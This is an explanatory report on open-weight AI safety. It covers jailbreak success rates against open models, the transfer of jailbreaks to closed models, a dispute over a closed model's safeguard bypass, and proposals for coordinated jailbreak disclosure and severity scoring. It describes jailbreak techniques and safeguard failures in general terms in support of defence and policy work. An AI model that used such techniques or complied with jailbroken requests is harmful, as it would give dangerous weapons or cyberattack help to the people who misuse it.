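Much of the defence research described above needed open weights. University researchers could hardly have developed circuit breakers or latent adversarial training with only chat access to a model, and Angell and colleagues needed weights to measure how similar models were. Kapoor and colleagues say that research on interpretability, security and safety often requires weights. They add that closed services can hinder such research because developers retire old models, which makes results impossible to reproduce, and use filters that obscure the behaviour researchers want to study.

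Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Releasing a model that large may matter more than releasing another small one, because defences that work on a model with 8 billion weights may not work on far larger models.

In the invented example, if research on the stronger open model eventually led to better defences that brought the break rate down to 8%, expected help would be 70.8 units. This is less than the 71 units the release would have produced with no effect on the closed model, so the transfer part of the sum would be negative.

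The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be judged by what it adds to the models already available. Researchers already have many open models, and a lack of resources, rather than a lack of larger open models, kept Xhonneux and colleagues from going beyond 7 billion weights. The case for a release is strongest when the model differs from existing ones in a way that matters for defence, such as its size or safety training.

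Kapoor and colleagues also expect open weights to make failures less uniform. Products that depend on one model share its flaws, whereas companies that can freely adapt an open model may end up with models that fail in more varied ways. But evidence on jailbreaks suggests that fine-tuned models tend to inherit the weaknesses of the model they came from, so many products built on one set of weights could still be jailbroken by the same prompt.

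### How well open models' safeguards hold

The risk of a release also depends on how easily people can get dangerous help from the open model itself. Recent tests suggest that they can usually get it, often without altering the weights.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The answers were detailed, and the model performed almost as well on biology, chemistry and coding tasks with the jailbreaks as without them.

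One of the three jailbreaks was an old prompt posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model 100% of the time and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took roughly 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The old prompt still worked because DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known weakness. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still block the prompt, but it can't block it on copies people have downloaded.

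Jailbreaks can be useful even to people who have the weights, because a prompt that works every time avoids the need to modify the model. The usual alternative is to remove the model's ability to refuse, but CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, reports that this is unreliable on the largest models and can damage them.

Other evaluators have found safeguards that barely work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that, in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.AI refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),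 got a similar result with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

By December 2026, Gray Swan was publishing comparable tests of 54 models. The figures below are the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds against three of the newest closed models.

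| Closed model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are far below those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the two sets of tests used different attacks, so the size of the difference means little. The tracker also covers how models behave as autonomous agents, and Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models did worst in this area.

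### Removing the knowledge instead

If refusals are so easy to get around, a developer can try to publish a model that has less dangerous knowledge in the first place. Casper and colleagues group the technical measures for open-weight models into five kinds:

- filtering harmful material out of the training data
- training the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove
- testing what it can do after someone has tampered with it
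- giving people partial access before publishing the weights
- tracing copies and modified versions after release

Filtering training data has produced some of the more encouraging results. Several teams have used it to greatly reduce what models know about biological threats. One team's filtering cost less than 1% as much as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and Casper and colleagues question how well filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

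Filtering also does nothing to stop transfer. A model that knows little about weapons can still have learned to refuse questions about them in the same way as a closed sibling, which would make it like the weak but closely related model in the example. It would be a less convenient stand-in, because an attacker could see that it had stopped refusing but couldn't tell from its poor answers whether the closed model would give good ones.

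The period of partial access before release would be a good time to check for this, because the developer can still change the open model or withhold it. The developer could collect the jailbreaks that outsiders find and try them on closed models, both its own and other companies'.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A transferred jailbreak can add at most the capability gap, *c* − *o* in the formula. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at less than a year in late 2025, in line with the 6 to 12 months cited by Casper and colleagues. More recent estimates are mostly shorter. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8 by the end of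 June.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK institute's finding that open models are further behind on complex cyber tasks than on narrow ones. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, as it did better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits but could not manage the hardest levels, where the leading American models were well ahead. TechInformed reports that in another part of the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it a way in.

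A transferred jailbreak is therefore most useful for the hardest tasks, which resemble the attack that needs 75 units. For easier tasks, an attacker can use an open model instead, which is consistent with the view that the weakest capable model sets the risk.

The advantage is temporary. UK AISI treats open models' lag behind closed ones as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Jailbreaks that transfer to closed models would shorten that time, since attackers would not have to wait for open models to catch up. A release that makes transfer easier could do harm in this way for a few months, until open models reach similar abilities.

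### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a closed model depended on the same comparison. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

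Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its findings to the administration on 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat.

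Anthropic did not withdraw them, and that evening it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to anyone outside the US or to any foreign national in the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models off for everyone.

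#### Anthropic's reply

The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them "without requiring a bypass". Anthropic later tested this more fully and found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration.

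This is a marginal-risk argument about a closed model. Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker no more help than was available elsewhere. It did not deny that the safeguard had failed. In the terms of the example, someone had broken the closed model but got 60 units instead of 80.

About 80 security executives and experts made a similar case in an open letter. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes them as saying that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. They concluded that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders for no real gain in safety. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask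 every day.

#### The government's side

Officials worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed more completely. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none went beyond the level Mythos had set. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

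That is also marginal reasoning, but about a different quantity. Anthropic compared other models with what Amazon had obtained, while the officials compared them with everything the underlying model could do, the full 80 units. Anthropic's comparison is the right one if the bypass was narrow and would have stayed so, but the officials' comparison is better if the bypass showed that someone could soon reach the rest of the model's capabilities.

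The accounts conflict on what the bypass unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) says it unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency reviewed the findings and concluded that users could remove the safeguards. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic's account is more specific because it lists the models that matched each result, while Fox Business doesn't identify any task that the bypass unlocked and that other models could not do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and an intelligence agency would have reasons not to publish details.

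The administration also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. In a Politico report quoted by Bracy, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. Sources close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, which he said the law did not require (S&P Global, 2026). Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules may not cover a model that people only use remotely.

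#### The return

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users regained access the next day. By then, Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Requests to Fable 5 that the classifier blocks now go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong.

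The quick return does not settle the dispute. It is consistent with Anthropic's view that the weakness was narrow, since one new classifier was enough to address it, and with the official's remark that the government needed a few weeks to prepare. No one reported that the bypass came from an open model. The case is evidence about substitutes for a closed model's help, and only indirect evidence about transfer.

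Anthropic also chose to block behaviour that it had described as routine defensive work. It explains this as a safety margin in which its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak gets help with those requests but not with dangerous ones.

Each release makes it easier to argue that other models already provide the same help. Eight open models that each add 2.5 units of help could all pass as negligible, but together they would raise the help available from open models from 60 units to 80. A jailbreak of the closed model would then add nothing, but only because the open models had already made all its help available. Developers could prevent this by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the latest models. They would have to agree on the date, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers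 of release based on tested safety, finds that they have no common standard even for deciding when to publish weights.

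## Reporting a jailbreak that affects several companies

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to fix it separately, but some may not know about it. Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find in AI systems, and that others tell only one developer even when the flaw affects many.

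Timing matters too. Suppose a researcher tells three companies about a jailbreak on the same day, and they need 2, 10 and 60 days to fix it. If the first company publishes the details along with its fix, attackers have 8 days to use the jailbreak on the second company's model and 58 days to use it on the third's. If no one publishes the details for 30 days, the second company will have fixed the jailbreak by then, but the third will be exposed for another 30 days. If the researcher tells only the first company, the other two don't start work until the details are public.

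Fixing a jailbreak without announcing it reveals less to attackers. Attackers can sometimes work out a software flaw from its patch, as Anthropic points out in its notes on Claude Fable 5's safeguards. They can't inspect a closed model's private filter this way, and can only notice that some prompts have stopped working. Most of the danger to other companies therefore comes from what the finder or the first company publishes.

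### Who accepts reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with a formal way to receive jailbreak reports in August. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families.

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | May the finder tell another company? |
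|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, after acceptance and a confidentiality agreement | Unclear |
| Anthropic, the same subjects | Bounty programme, on similar conditions | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no confidentiality agreement | Yes, expressly |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of any vulnerability programme they run | No programme terms to settle it |

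The two bounty programmes have broad confidentiality terms. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbid participants to disclose any jailbreak without express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that neither agreement clearly allows a participant to report the same jailbreak to a second company. Signing is therefore most awkward for researchers whose jailbreak affects several companies, since all of those companies need to know about it.

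Companies can write different terms, as Anthropic did for its cyber programme. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected companies. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government's export-control order led the company to suspend Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the openness better than any difference in how severe the risk is, and they would like the same terms for weapons jailbreaks.

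A researcher who doesn't want to sign has few good options. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. Looking for jailbreaks may also violate a developer's usage policy, and it is unclear whether the usual legal protections for security research apply. Some researchers instead post their findings on social media, where developers and attackers can see them at the same time.

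### The developers' side

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to use the feedback tools inside its products. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that the company defines, and that Google sends reports of content violations elsewhere.

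Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. They also tried the two feedback tools. One lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but the user gets no confirmation and can't track what happens next. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, on which Google states that it may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the method that produced it.

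Both sides have some evidence. Anthropic's quick response to Amazon's technique shows that a report can lead to a fix. But the fix was narrow, and Google is probably right that removing the underlying weakness takes a long time. The report is still worth accepting, since the people working on that weakness would presumably want to see it.

Confidentiality has a stronger justification. A jailbreak published before the fix can help people do serious harm, and every additional recipient is another possible leak. If each company that receives a report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three companies and 22% with twelve:

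1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

The 2% is invented, but the calculation gives a reason to tell only the companies whose models the jailbreak works on. It doesn't justify silence after those companies have all fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for some secrecy and object mainly to agreements that never expire.

They also suspect that some developers ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them. Legal scholars have warned about that incentive since 2024. The motive is plausible, but they don't show that it explains any particular company's silence, and outsiders couldn't tell it from the silence of an overworked safety team.

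Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* reports that member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and gives jailbreaks as an example. Its *Progress Update* describes the agreement as voluntary. The agreement could spare a researcher from contacting each member, but only if the first company passes the report on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement, which would show whether a report to one member usually reaches the rest.

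### A clearing house

Software companies faced much the same problem decades ago. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws, worked with the affected companies on fixes and arranged when everyone may publish. No single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would do the same for jailbreaks:

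1. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
2. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists to check whether the answers are really dangerous.
3. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited period of secrecy and help the developers share fixes.
4. When that period ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

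Until such an organisation exists, they ask developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements so that researchers can tell governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. These changes need no new institution, and Anthropic has already made some of them for cybersecurity. The people making the proposal have a stake in it, since they find jailbreaks themselves and it would bring people like them credit and money. But developers have an equally obvious stake in how their own models' failures are graded.

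The clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also combine several jobs that the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants to keep apart. The Forum argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a mechanism that confuses them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. For instance, a company that wants help with a fix might share less if the same office publishes statistics on its failures. One organisation could still do both jobs if it kept the technical details separate from the published figures.

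FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system, provides part of what is needed to report a jailbreak that affects several companies. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 questions to 53. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report a flaw that affected several developers. The answer was often to fill in several different forms, because companies don't pass reports on by default.

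With FLARE-AI, the finder answers at least six questions. The tool then writes a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should get it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. But when they released the tool on 1 July, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations received reports from it directly.

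CERT/CC is one of the destinations for FLARE-AI reports. Carnegie Mellon University says its experts will review a report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. This review matters because many jailbreaks that worked on some companies' models in FAR.AI's tests failed on others. Zhu and colleagues therefore overstate how well attacks transfer when they write that an attack on one system "will likely succeed on another". If finders send every report to every developer, safety teams will have to sort through many jailbreaks that don't affect them. A coordinator could try the jailbreak on each model first, which would also limit how many people see it.

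FLARE-AI does not override confidentiality agreements. Someone who has signed one with the first company still has to check whether sending the report to a second company would break it.

### Scoring severity

Developers also need some agreement on which reports are urgent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that each company grades jailbreaks by its own, often unpublished, rules, so one company may treat a jailbreak as critical while another pays it little attention. Two severity scales proposed in 2026 are meant to make grading more consistent.

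After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work. It has four parts:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
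- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

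The number of models affected can matter indirectly, though it is not one of the four parts. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, so a jailbreak posted against one company's model starts with a higher score at the next company. The score for capability gain may be lower, however. If another company's jailbroken model counts as a tool that attackers already have, each company could treat a jailbreak that works everywhere as minor because it also works on the others' models. Reviewers can partly correct for this, since one of the listed reasons to raise a level is that nobody can fix the weakness soon, which might well be true of a flaw that many models share.

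In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Whether transfer raises the score depends on what "scope" covers. If it means the range of harmful tasks, as breadth does on Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that works on one model could score as high as one that works on ten.

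An older kind of scale counts models directly. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, *M* is the share of tested models it works on, *R* is the share of subjects it works on, and *F* is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose 0DIN tests a jailbreak on ten models from five companies, it works on two subjects out of three, and the answers average 0.8. The jailbreak scores about 5.1 if it works on only one model and 8.4 if it works on all ten.

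| Scale | What it scores | Does working on several models raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Capability gain, breadth of tasks, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Not directly |
| Frontier Model Forum's proposal | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment | Depends on the meaning of "scope" |
| Jailbreak Evaluation Framework | Companies, models, subjects, quality of answers | Yes, by up to 4 points out of 10 |

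A severity score could reasonably leave out the number of models affected. If the risk depends on the capable model with the weakest safeguards, a tenth vulnerable model adds little risk. Counting models can also reward jailbreaks of easy targets. 0DIN guards against this by requiring a jailbreak to work on at least one model besides Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, which it considers too easy to jailbreak.

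The number of affected companies determines who needs a warning and how long it will take until all of them have a fix. The simplest solution would be to report this number separately from the jailbreak's severity. A developer that receives a report of a moderately severe jailbreak could then see that five other companies are also affected, and delay its announcement.

### A technique withheld from everyone

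In July 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak technique said to work on all leading models, but withheld the details. Keeping them private protects all the developers from people who would copy the technique. However, the developers cannot work on a fix unless they receive the details in confidence, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

Results from the same summer leave it unclear whether such a technique is likely. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so a method that worked on every leading model would have been well beyond the usual public techniques. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks, and a technique doesn't have to be universal to work on every model.

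If the claim were true, 0DIN's formula would give the technique 4 points for its reach alone, while Anthropic's scale would give it none for reach. Anthropic's scale would also give it zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter kept it confidential. Nobody could score the capability gain without seeing the models' answers. A clearing house could have tested the technique on each model in private and published only which ones failed. The public would have learned more than it did from the announcement, and attackers would have learned very little.

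### Copies that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix eventually reaching the people who need it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies already downloaded, so there is no date by which all of them will be safe.

Old software has a similar problem, since many people never install updates. But people running faulty software are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to install the patch, whereas someone running a downloaded model may want the jailbreak to work.

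Keeping the jailbreak secret indefinitely would do little to protect the open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove its safety training. But companies that offer the model as a service or build products on it can put a filter in front of it, so they need a warning before the details are public. The original developer may not know who all these companies are. CERT/CC plans to use public notices to reach them, and a notice can identify the affected models without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

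If the same jailbreak also works on closed models, the finder should wait for the companies that run them to fix it before publishing anything about the open model. A detailed report would give attackers a method to try on every closed service that had not yet fixed the problem, even though publishing may seem harmless because existing copies of the open-weight model can't be fixed.
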